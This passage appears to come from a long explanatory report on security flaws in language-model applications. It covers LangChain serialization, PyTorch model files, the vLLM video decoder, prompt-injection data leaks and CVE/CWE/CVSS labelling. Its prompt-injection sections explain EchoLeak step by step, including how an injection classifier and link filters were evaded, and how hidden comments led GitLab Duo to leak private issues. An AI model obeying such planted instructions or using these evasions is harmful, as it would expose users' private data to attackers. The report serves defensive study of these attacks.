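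Paperclip's remaining flaw was in how it handled requests without a login. The server labelled these requests as having no user and passed them on, and each endpoint's own code was supposed to reject them, but several endpoints lacked the checks. Outsiders could read instructions written for agents and server configuration details. Someone who knew the identifier of an agent's run could also retrieve another company's issue data. The developers added the missing checks, and Layani recommends that agent platforms reject requests by default unless an endpoint is explicitly public.

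Layani gives a CVE identifier only for the import flaw. The other two have GitHub advisory numbers, even though the browser attack lets a website run commands on a developer's computer.

### LangChain's reserved marker

Programs often save an object, such as a conversation, and restore it later. Serialization converts the object into text or bytes, and deserialization turns these back into an object. Creating an object can have side effects, such as opening a file or contacting another server. If an attacker controls the saved data, they may be able to choose which objects the program creates and what those objects do.

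CVE-2025-68664 is a flaw in how LangChain saves and loads data. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key, and when its loading function finds that key, it rebuilds the object that the data describes. User data can contain the same key, so the saving function should have wrapped such data in an extra layer so that the loading function would not rebuild it as an object. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) explains that the saving function did not add this layer, so user data could return as a trusted LangChain object.

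The researcher who found the flaw, from the security company Cyata, had been examining the loading function, where the dangerous behaviour occurs. The mistake was a missing step in the saving function. Cyata (2025) suggests that nobody noticed it for two and a half years because a missing line is harder to spot than a bad one.

A model can put the reserved key into the saved data. Its response includes fields of structured data alongside the text, and an attacker can influence these fields through prompt injection. In the spreadsheet service, a cell with malicious instructions could get the model to include the key in one of them. If the service saved the response in its conversation history and loaded it again for the next question, LangChain would rebuild the attacker's data as an object. This could happen even if the developer never called the saving or loading functions directly, because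 LangChain uses them internally for features such as message history and one version of its event streaming. GitHub lists 12 ways an application could be vulnerable.

The boundary that failed here was inside the application. Developers had reason to trust data their own program had saved, but some of that data came from a model reading untrusted input. The data could arrive through prompt injection, but a user could sometimes supply it directly.

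The main risk was theft of secrets. Saved LangChain objects can contain a placeholder for a secret, such as a model provider's key. By default, the loading function replaced the placeholder with the value of an environment variable, and the attacker could choose which one. If the application returned the rebuilt data to the conversation, the attacker could read the secret.

Cyata also found a method that worked even if the attacker couldn't see any replies. It used a class (a template for creating objects) from LangChain's package for Amazon Web Services. Creating an object of this class sent a request to a server, and the attacker could choose the server and put a secret in the request. GitHub's advisory says attackers could create objects from only three LangChain packages, which don't include the Amazon one. Anyone who assessed their exposure from the advisory alone might have overlooked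 this method.

The evidence for code execution is weaker. Cyata found that an attacker could create a template object containing Python code, but the code would run only if the application later used the template. The researcher suspected that loading the object might be enough in some cases but had not found such a case.

LangChain released fixes in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. The saving function now wraps data that contains the reserved key. By default, the loading function no longer fills in secrets from environment variables, and it now creates a narrower range of objects and blocks the risky type of template. Either of the first two changes to the loading function would have limited the damage from a mistake in the saving function.

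These changes missed some older code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) describes internal features that still allowed the loading function to create any trusted LangChain object and a faulty check that let some hostile data avoid the wrapping. LangChain fixed both problems in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. GitLab notes that applications were unlikely to be vulnerable if they converted each user's input to plain text before passing it to LangChain.

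### Code in PyTorch model files

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has long saved them in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, which can include calling a function with particular inputs. An ordinary pickle loader follows these instructions, so a hostile file can run code before anyone asks the model a question.

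PyTorch's weights_only option is supposed to restrict what the loader does. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package, versions [,2.6.0)* (2025) notes that PyTorch's documentation described the option as secure and warned users never to load untrusted files without it. The researcher Ji'an Zhou then showed that a file could run code even with the option on (CVE-2025-32434), as GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025) reports.

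The cause was an old file format, according to a comment in a Red Hat bug report (2025). PyTorch had no safe way to load files in this format, and it loaded them unsafely even with weights_only turned on. Version 2.6.0 added a check to prevent this. The boundary between the file's author and the machine loading it had failed, which left even users who had followed the documentation exposed.

The flaw also undid a fix in vLLM, a program for running language models. vLLM's developers had turned on weights_only in response to an earlier report of hostile model files. Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357* explains that this did not solve the problem for anyone using a version of PyTorch older than 2.6.0. Those users had to update both vLLM and PyTorch.

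Researchers have since found other ways around the option. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* summarises a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference about TorchScript, another PyTorch format. TorchScript files use a separate loading process with more than 2,000 built-in operations, two of which let a malicious file read and write other files on the machine. Some projects required a particular old version of PyTorch, so their users remained exposed long after a fix was available.

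The restricted loader also had a flaw, CVE-2026-24747, that let a malformed file corrupt memory and potentially run code. Positive Technologies' *Facebook · Pytorch · CVE-2026-24747* lists version 2.10.0 as the fix. A format that stored only numbers and their arrangement would be easier to secure, because the loader would have no instructions to follow.

These flaws matter more for AI products than for most software because people routinely download models made by strangers. An attacker who persuades them to try a malicious model can run code on each vulnerable machine that loads it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows that the first of these flaws was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

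### vLLM's video decoder

vLLM is an inference server, which means it loads a model and answers requests from applications. If the model accepts video, a request can include the web address of a video file. vLLM downloads the file and passes it to OpenCV, an image-processing library that comes with a copy of the video decoder FFmpeg. The decoder turns the file into frames for the model, and an error in this step let an attacker take over the server before the model received anything.

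The videos in this attack store brightness at full resolution and colour at half resolution in each direction, so each set of colour data takes up a quarter as many bytes as the brightness data. The file format also lets a video's author reassign these sets of data. FFmpeg followed such a reassignment without checking the sizes, so it could write the brightness data into the smaller space for colour.

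The excess is three quarters of W × H. PyPA's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) uses a 150-by-64-pixel frame as an example. The decoder writes 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte space and overwrites the next 7,200 bytes of memory. Those bytes may include the address of a function that the program will call later. An attacker who replaces this address can make the program call a different function and run commands.

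To do this reliably, the attacker needs to know where functions are in memory. Operating systems make this difficult by placing programs at random addresses. But vLLM had a second flaw. If someone sent it an invalid image, its error message included the memory address of an internal object. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* states that this reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight.

vLLM did not require a login by default. Some operators had turned on its key check, but PyPA notes that one endpoint processed the hostile request before checking the key. Two boundaries had therefore failed: the login check and the decoder's limit on how much it could write. Servers were vulnerable only if they ran a model that accepted video.

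An attacker who controlled an inference server could potentially read the prompts and replies of every application using it, or change the replies. An application could then receive answers written by the attacker even if its developer had handled the model's output carefully. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 3 February 2026.

vLLM fixed the attack in version 0.14.1. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that the new version removes memory addresses from image error messages. This makes the decoder flaw much harder to exploit but does not by itself repair the decoder, which is part of a different product.

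The CVE Record's title and weakness type also describe the heap address leaked in the error message, but its description explains that an attacker can combine the leak with the decoder flaw to run code (OpenCVE, *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error*, 2026). Someone who read only the title could think this was a minor leak and miss that it can help an attacker take over the server.

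## What can injected instructions do when no generated code runs?

An application can leak its users' data even if it never runs generated code and its server has no ordinary flaws. Its model may need permission to search a mailbox, read private files or send messages, and an attacker who gets instructions into the prompt can try to exploit that access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

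### A compiler and a billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy explains the problem with a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

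Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. The compiler had both the customer's authority and its own, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file.

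Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and lets its holder use the file. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Nobody could direct the output to the billing file without having a capability for it.

David C applies the idea of the confused deputy to language models. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they don't enforce any boundary between instructions and data. Developers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. Hardy's point about permissions also applies, since a harmless assistant can become dangerous when it gains a new tool, even if its existing code doesn't change.

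### Three conditions for harm

An injected instruction causes harm only if three conditions hold:

1. Text written by the attacker reaches the model.
2. The model can reach private data or a tool with serious effects.
3. Something carries the result out, such as a link, an image request or a public comment.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the data-stealing version of this the "lethal trifecta". If the attacker wants an action instead of data, one tool can meet the last two conditions. A payment tool, for example, provides both a serious action and the means to carry it out, so blocking links and images would not stop an unauthorized payment.

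Removing any one condition stops the attack. In the sales spreadsheet example, the service could refuse files from outside the company, deny the model access to other customers' data, or display replies as plain text with no links or images. Each choice makes the service less useful.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can question it, but anyone can send them an email. In the report that Willison's post discusses, which has the same title, Ravia (2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs used a single email to extract data through Copilot. They called the attack EchoLeak, and it became CVE-2025-32711. It worked as follows:

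1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injection, but the researchers got past it by writing as if to the human recipient and never mentioning AI.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot searched the organisation's data for relevant passages and added them to the prompt, including part of the email.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address, which it included in the answer as the location of an image.
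4. The employee's browser tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared. The request delivered the data to the attacker.

The second step depended on Copilot retrieving the email. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on common workplace topics and repeating the instructions in each one. Many different questions could then match one of the sections.

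Two more defences could have stopped the model's answer from reaching the attacker's server. Copilot removed outside links and images from answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write them in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and the researchers used another. The browser enforced a content security policy, a list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images, and the attacker's domain was not on the list.

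To get around the policy, the researchers looked for a service on a permitted domain that would fetch any address it received. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams had no such requirement. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker. Teams was therefore a confused deputy too, because it used its own permission on behalf of an attacker the policy would have blocked.

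Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open a link, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The attacker could take only what was then in the model's context, which might include the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved. The email also contained an instruction never to mention it, so that the answer would not list it as a source. Isolating generated code would not have helped, since the attack didn't run any.

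*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar leak in Copilot from February 2024, which Microsoft fixed that July. An email got the assistant to search the user's inbox and use invisible characters to hide what it found in a link. The user had to click that link, so the new element in EchoLeak was the automatic loading.

Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft still issued a CVE identifier and published the record on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has a dash in place of the affected version and carries the tag for services that run only on their supplier's machines. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

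The record does not describe the fix, but Reddy and Gujral mention two changes. Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, which would remove the first condition wherever customers turned them on. Copilot also began stripping some kinds of links and images from outside content before the model reads it. This makes the third condition harder to meet, but an attacker might still describe an address in words in an email and ask the model to write the link.

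### Private issues in GitLab

GitLab is a platform where developers store code and discuss bugs and tasks in pages called issues. A public project can have private issues and internal comments that only its members see. GitLab's assistant, Duo Chat, can read these on a member's behalf.

*Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) describes a way to use that access, found in March 2024. The attacker posted a comment with instructions for the assistant on a public issue, and could hide these instructions from human readers. When a project member asked Duo Chat about the issue, it read the comment along with everything else on the page. It then presented a link that appeared to lead to a fuller summary but contained text from the internal comments. If the member clicked the link, the text went to the attacker's server.

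In a second version of the attack, the injected instructions told Duo Chat to use its issue-reading tool on a private issue in another project that the member could see but the attacker couldn't. The attacker had to know the issue's address, and in joaxcar's demonstration the member had to ask two questions. The injections worked about one time in three.

joaxcar separated the flaw into two parts. The assistant's obedience to comments would be hard to fix, but its freedom to create links to any website would not. GitLab could stop displaying formatted links, allow only approved domains, or warn users before they left the site. The first two options would remove the third condition, at least for links. A warning leaves the decision to a user who has no reason to suspect the link.

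GitLab (2025) released the fix for this flaw, CVE-2024-3303, on 12 February 2025, almost 11 months after the report. Its advisory lists the affected versions, starting with 16.0, but does not describe the change that closed the leak, so it is unclear which condition GitLab removed. Many organisations run GitLab on their own machines and had to install the new version, whereas Microsoft's customers did not have to do anything about EchoLeak.

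GitLab received a report of another Duo leak the same day. Legit Security, which found the leak, could steal source code from private projects through images that the browser loaded automatically. Cybersecurity News' *GitLab Duo Vulnerability* reports that GitLab stopped Duo from displaying unsafe HTML that pointed to domains outside gitlab.com. That change removed the third condition for this attack and would work however the attacker worded the instructions.

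Less than four months later, rogerace (2025) found a leak that needed no outside domain, described in *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request*. It exploited the Duo feature that reviews proposed code changes. The attacker added a comment to a public discussion, using GitLab's formatting to hide everything except a greeting. The hidden text contained instructions for Duo to look up any confidential issues mentioned in the discussion and include their titles in its review. When a project member requested a review, Duo looked up the titles with the member's permissions and published them where the attacker could read them. In rogerace's tests, Duo never did this without the injected comment.

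The damage in that case was small, since the leak exposed only issue titles. But GitLab's restriction on outside domains could not have prevented the leak, because the data left through an ordinary public comment. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* describes a later GitLab patch for what seems to be the same flaw.

### Older flaws in tool arguments

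When a model calls a tool, it supplies the tool's arguments, such as a search term, a file name or a web address. A tool that uses these arguments without checking them can have flaws that web developers have known about for decades.

| Argument | What happens if the tool trusts it | Name of the flaw | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search term for a database | The database executes part of the term as a command | SQL injection | Use a parameterised query |
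| A file name | The name leads out of the permitted folder, and the tool opens a file somewhere else | Path traversal | Work out the full location and check that it is inside the folder |
| A web address | The server contacts an internal system that the attacker can't reach directly | Server-side request forgery | Contact only approved destinations, including after redirects |

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, which connects AI applications to the company's cloud services, had a flaw of the third kind. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26118* states that an authorised attacker could use server-side request forgery to gain privileges over a network. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26118* attributes the flaw to poor validation of web addresses or resource identifiers, and notes that the server typically runs with elevated privileges. According to Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026), the forged request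 could make the server reveal its managed identity token, a credential Azure issues to let a program use other cloud services. The attacker could then reach whatever the server could, such as databases or virtual machines.

The description doesn't mention a model, and an authorised attacker could presumably send the hostile address directly. But a model connected to the server fills in the same arguments, so an outsider without an account who could inject instructions into the model's prompt might get it to send the hostile address with its user's authorisation. This is an inference from how MCP tools work, and Microsoft did not report such an attack.

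Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26118* lists version 2.0.0-beta.17 as the fix for customers to install. A proper check on the destination would remove the second condition for this attack, because the tool could no longer reach the credential. The check would work whether the address came from a person or a model. But argument checks can't detect a valid request with a bad purpose. In joaxcar's attack, the private issue had a valid address, and Duo Chat used the permissions of a member who was allowed to read it.

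### Recognising attacks or limiting their effects

A filter that tries to recognise hostile text may stop careless attackers, and a developer can add one without removing any features. But EchoLeak is strong evidence against relying on one. Microsoft had trained a classifier for this purpose, and the researchers got past it by changing who the email seemed to address. David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

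Ravia accepts that detection is difficult but thinks a narrower target might help. EchoLeak's email asked for information from outside the email, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation". Aim Labs has developed a product that looks for this pattern, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The pattern is more specific than "hostile text", but some honest emails fit it too, such as one from a customer who writes "please check this against our contract".

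Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly partitioning outside content, but the tags they suggest are not a hard boundary, so their proposal is closer to a filter than to Hardy's capabilities.

Blocking exit channels is more reliable, because the block applies regardless of what the attacker writes. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon did this for its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. But it is hard to find every channel. Copilot's link filter missed a variant of link notation, and its content security policy allowed a domain that would forward requests anywhere. GitLab blocked outside domains, but Duo could still publish private information on GitLab itself.

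Microsoft fixed another Copilot leak in 2026. The Next Web reports that the security company Varonis combined three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search, so that one click on a microsoft.com link could expose a user's emails, calendar entries and files. The attack was different from EchoLeak, which came a year earlier, and it needed a click, but the result was much the same. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the vulnerability as fully mitigated on Microsoft's side.

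Limiting the model's authority would have stopped more of these attacks. David C recommends a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, Copilot could not have read internal files while an outsider's email was in its prompt, and Duo could not have opened private issues after reading a stranger's comment. The limit on Duo would have prevented both the 2024 leak through links and the 2025 leak through reviews, without GitLab having to anticipate either channel.

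However, a strict version of the rule would stop employees from comparing outside messages with internal documents, which is part of why they use Copilot. A developer could restore some of this usefulness by splitting the work between two models. One would read only the employee's request and decide which tools to use. The other would read the customer's email, with no access to tools, and return a few fixed fields such as an order number and a date. Server code would check the fields and pass them on. An attacker could still falsify the order number, but could not choose a new tool or destination. This works best for routine tasks whose steps the developer can predict.

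The suppliers in these cases mostly repaired exits or individual tools, so the cases are better evidence of how the alternatives fail than of how well limits on authority work in practice. A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, gives some indication of how well those limits work. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the assistant started any of nine built-in tasks on a click, without checking that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could therefore forge the click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. A filter for hostile text would probably have found nothing, because the task was built into Claude. Manifold Security, which discovered the flaw, rated it high severity by default and critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

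## How are these flaws classified and scored?

A CVE Record usually includes a CWE entry, which classifies the flaw, and a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. Developers can use the classification to work out what kind of repair the flaw needs, and security teams use the score to decide what to repair first. But analysts often give very similar flaws in language model applications different classifications or scores.

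### Root causes and levels of detail

MITRE maintains CWE and sorts its weaknesses into four levels, which MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines:

- A pillar is the most abstract. The pillar for improper neutralization (CWE-707) covers failures to make input safe before passing it to another component.
- A class is more specific but usually still independent of any language or technology. Command injection (CWE-77) is a class.
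- A base weakness has enough detail to suggest ways of detecting and preventing it. Operating system command injection (CWE-78) is one.
- A variant applies to a certain type of product, typically a particular language or technology. Eval injection (CWE-95) covers programs that pass untrusted text to a function that runs it as code.

MITRE prefers records to use base weaknesses because a class is often too vague to guide a repair. It also wants records to name a flaw's root cause rather than its impact. For example, remote code execution is an impact that can result from a missing login check (Langflow), unsafe deserialization (PyTorch) or a decoder that writes past its allotted memory (vLLM), and each of these causes needs a different repair.

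Wrong labels also distort statistics. MITRE publishes an annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, based on how common each weakness is in CVE Records and how severe the resulting flaws are on average. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) mentions that the people who write the records often choose weakness entries that are too broad.

A record for Agno, a framework for building agents, shows how a description can obscure a flaw's cause. *CVE-2026-37003* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, first describes the flaw as remote code execution via prompt injection, which names an impact and an attack. The next sentence gives the weakness, which is that Agno's tools pass unchecked model output to functions that run code. INCIBE listed the flaw's type as unavailable.

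### The entries that recur

Seven entries cover many of the flaws in language model applications.

| Entry | Level | What the product does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427, input used for prompting | Base | Builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell this data from the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1426, unvalidated model output | Base | Fails to check a generative model's output against the product's security, content or privacy policy |
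| CWE-77, command injection | Class | Builds a command from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change its meaning |
| CWE-78, OS command injection | Base | Makes the same mistake with a command for the operating system |
| CWE-94, code injection | Base | Makes the same mistake with program code |
| CWE-184, incomplete list of disallowed inputs | Base | Relies on a list of forbidden inputs that has gaps |
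| CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data | Base | Turns untrusted data back into objects without making sure that the result will be valid |

Flowise's list of forbidden code patterns is an example of CWE-184. MS-Agent, another agent framework, filtered operating system commands in a similar way, and SecurityWeek reports that attackers could get past its six layers of checks. ag2, an open-source agent framework, provides an example of CWE-502 because it stored cached data in Python's pickle format by default. Aikido's *ag2 is vulnerable to Insecure Deserialization* (2026) explains that anyone who could change the cache files could run code when ag2 read them. The fix made the disk cache an optional component and kept the data in memory when that component was missing.

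MITRE's *CWE-1427* places the prompting weakness under command injection, treating a prompt as a command to the model. This implies that developers can fix it as they fix other injection flaws, by neutralising the input. MITRE's first example is a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second entry's number, and the repaired program rejects anything that isn't a correctly formatted number. This repair works because the chatbot needs only two numbers, but the spreadsheet service has to accept questions in ordinary language, so it has no fixed format to enforce.

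In MITRE's second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its instructions. The improved version also instructs the model never to reveal the token. MITRE says this significantly reduces the risk, then recommends keeping secrets out of the instructions altogether. That recommendation protects the token much better than the improved code does, because a model can't reveal a secret it never received. MITRE also rates cleaning user input as highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with EchoLeak's success against Microsoft's classifier.

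According to the entry, analysts should use CWE-1427 only if the mistake is in how the product builds the prompt. A different entry may fit jailbreaks, or indirect injection from a source the product should not have trusted. In line with this advice, some records have a second label. For example, a hostile code repository could replace the instructions for the AI assistant in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. GCVE lists this flaw under both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source.

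### The AI view and CWE 5.0

On 30 April 2026, MITRE released CWE 4.20, which added view 1448 for AI-related weaknesses. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience. This one gathered 17 weaknesses that were already in CWE.

The view has two parts. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (category 1446) contains four entries: CWE-1426, CWE-1427, one for recognition systems that attackers can fool with altered images or sounds, and one for model settings that produce too many errors. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* (category 1447) contains 16, including code injection, path traversal and missing authorization. Three of the four AI-specific entries also appear in the general category. The view omits some weaknesses that matter in these products, such as CWE-184 and missing authentication (CWE-306), which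 was the mistake in Ruflo's tool bridge.

Analysts must label a vulnerability with an individual weakness, not with the view or either category. MITRE asks them to consider whether that weakness is unique to AI or a general one in software that happens to use AI. MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses behind them. It also observes that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software, and the flaws in Langflow and Paperclip fit this pattern.

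MITRE also considers the distinction between instructions and data less fundamental for CWE than many AI researchers do. CWE classifies insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or a model's training data. A model's tendency to follow injected instructions can therefore count as a weakness even if the code has no errors.

CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, mostly changed how the catalogue stores information:

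- "Categories" became "groupings", because people confused categories with classes.
- Entries can now state which aspects of a weakness they describe, such as a behaviour, a resource or a type of technology.
- MITRE can mark two weaknesses as overlapping, where neither is a more specific form of the other.
- Entries can refer to stages of AI development. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a copy of the entry kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, now identifies training as a stage at which the weakness can arise.

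The release also added 16 weaknesses and withdrew three, for a total of 956. It did not change the definition of CWE-1427 or the advice on when to use it. Some of the structural changes could break tools that read CWE automatically, so MITRE released version 4.21 the same day in the old format.

### One flaw under three labels

Suppose the spreadsheet service runs the model's programs with the server's full permissions, and a user's question gets the model to write a program that reads stored passwords. An analyst could reasonably give this flaw any of three labels.

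| Label | Repair it suggests | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427, prompt injection | Restrict the question, mark it as untrusted, or train the model to ignore instructions in it | Makes it less likely to work, but the attacker can rephrase the question |
| CWE-1426, unvalidated output | Check the program before running it | Stops it only if the check covers every dangerous operation |
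| CWE-94, code injection | Stop running generated code, or isolate it from the passwords | Stops the theft even if the model obeys the attacker |

All three labels describe the flaw accurately, but CWE-94 is the most useful to the developer because it suggests the most reliable fix. An analyst who chooses only CWE-1427 may encourage the developer to rewrite the prompt without changing the rest of the program.

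CWE also allows for chains, in which one weakness leads to another. MITRE's entry for CWE-1427 gives an example of prompt injection leading to code injection, which matches the Vanna.AI flaw. Listing both weaknesses shows the developer how the attack starts and where to stop it. CWE-94 wouldn't apply to EchoLeak, which ran no generated code, but CWE-1426 would suggest a useful repair, which is to check the image addresses in Copilot's answers.

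### MoviePilot and ag2

Two records from autumn 2026 show how much the choice of label can vary. The first, CVE-2026-77931, concerns MoviePilot, a media library manager with an AI agent that can run commands on its host machine. GCVE's *CWE-1427* reproduces this record. The second, CVE-2026-113663, concerns a flaw in ag2 other than the one in its cache. The security company OffSeq summarises it in *CVE-2026-113663* (2026).

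| | MoviePilot | ag2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker's text goes | From a web page, search result or torrent description to the model, then to the operating system's command shell | Through a filter in a component called ShellAdapter to the command shell |
| Why the filter failed | The model could use a setting that confirms a dangerous command, which bypassed the list of forbidden ones | It did not block line breaks, so an attacker could add further commands |
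| Label | CWE-1427 | CWE-78 and CWE-184 |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Fixed version | None listed; affects versions up to 3.1.5 | 1.1.1 |

In both ag2 and MoviePilot, an attacker's text got past a filter and reached the shell. VulnCheck titled the MoviePilot record "Command Injection" but listed only CWE-1427. A developer who searched for command injection flaws by CWE number would find ag2 but miss MoviePilot.

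The ag2 labels point to the faulty code, which is the filter and the shell call. The MoviePilot label points to the prompt, although an easier mistake to fix was that the program let the model give the confirmation meant to guard against dangerous commands. CWE-184 wouldn't describe this mistake, because even a complete list of forbidden commands would have failed. CWE-78 would have been a helpful second label. MITRE's advice on indirect injection also casts some doubt on using CWE-1427 alone, since the hostile instructions came from outside sources.

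Amazon used both kinds of label for a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding service. The record reproduced by CIRCL lists CWE-78 and CWE-1427, so a search for either would find it. It also lists several models with which the attack could work, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. This dependence on the model matters to anyone trying to reproduce the flaw, but no CWE entry conveys it.

Counts of these labels are poor evidence of how common prompt injection is. By early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, while GCVE had 10,094 entries under CWE-78. Some of the 32 don't involve language models, such as flaws in IBM's operating system IBM i and in an installer from Johnson Controls. Both programs could load an attacker's code in place of the intended file, so whoever labeled the flaws probably meant CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths.

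### Lists of risks and attack techniques

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for language model applications. The 2025 edition starts with prompt injection and includes improper output handling, excessive agency, supply chain problems and misinformation. OWASP wrote the list to help developers decide what to worry about, so it includes problems that no patch can fix. A chatbot that confidently gives wrong medical advice is a misinformation risk even if its software works as designed.

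Several of these risks correspond to CWE entries. Improper output handling is close to CWE-1426. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools or permissions than its task requires. MITRE now lists it as another name for CWE-250, which covers running with unnecessary privileges. In the MoviePilot case, OWASP's list would point to prompt injection and excessive agency, but excessive agency is missing from the CVE Record.

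MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It lists prompt injection as a technique, with separate entries for direct and indirect forms. A company investigating an attack like EchoLeak could use ATLAS to describe the attacker's steps in order, from planting the instructions to extracting the data. The same technique can exploit different weaknesses, so a developer cannot determine from an ATLAS entry what to repair.

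### Working out a CVSS score

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. In version 3.1, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight properties of a flaw, and a formula converts the values into a base score. For example, a flaw might be easy to exploit over a network, without an account or anyone else's help, and let an attacker read and change all the server's data and shut the server down. The flaw in Langflow's code checker is close to this case.

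| Property | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability impact | High | 0.56 each |

The eighth property, scope, is "unchanged" here, meaning the harm stays within resources under the same security authority as the vulnerable component. Scope has no weight of its own, but it determines which version of the formula applies.

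The first part of the calculation measures impact:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The second part measures how easy the flaw is to exploit:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The total is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, giving a base score of 9.8. If the attack requires user interaction, the user interaction weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers the second part to 2.84, the total to 8.71 and the score to 8.8. CVSS 3.1 classes scores of 9.0 and above as critical, so this change lowers the flaw's rating from critical to high.

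MoviePilot and ag2 both score 8.8, although the MoviePilot attack requires user interaction but no account, while the ag2 attack requires only an account with basic privileges. The scores match because required user interaction and low privileges both have a weight of 0.62 in the formula when scope is unchanged.

### Whether opening a document counts as interaction

CVSS 3.1 counts user interaction as required when a person other than the attacker has to take part in the attack. A user who uploads a poisoned spreadsheet and asks a question about it takes part, even though they do nothing careless, so the flaw would score 8.8. With the same file-handling code, the flaw would score 9.8 if the service fetched and summarised the file automatically each night, because nobody would need to take part.

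Two flaws in OpenHuman, a desktop assistant, illustrate this distinction. According to vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, a background agent read new messages from the user's connected accounts every 20 minutes by default. Instructions in a message could make the agent send email without asking for approval, and the record lists no user interaction. The other flaw involved hostile tool descriptions from an MCP server. The user first had to connect OpenHuman to that server, which is listed in the record as user interaction.

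Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and rated user interaction as "none", even though the employee had to ask Copilot a question. "Required" seems the better rating, because the definition of user interaction covers participation by anyone other than the attacker. It would have lowered the score to 8.2. Microsoft's choice is still defensible in practice, since employees ask Copilot questions all day and the attacker only has to wait.

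CVSS 4.0 divides user interaction into passive and active. Passive interaction is something the person would ordinarily do, such as visiting a web page. Active interaction requires a deliberate step, such as importing a file or dismissing a warning. Asking Copilot an ordinary question would probably count as passive. VulnCheck chose passive for MoviePilot, where the user only has to let the agent read hostile content.

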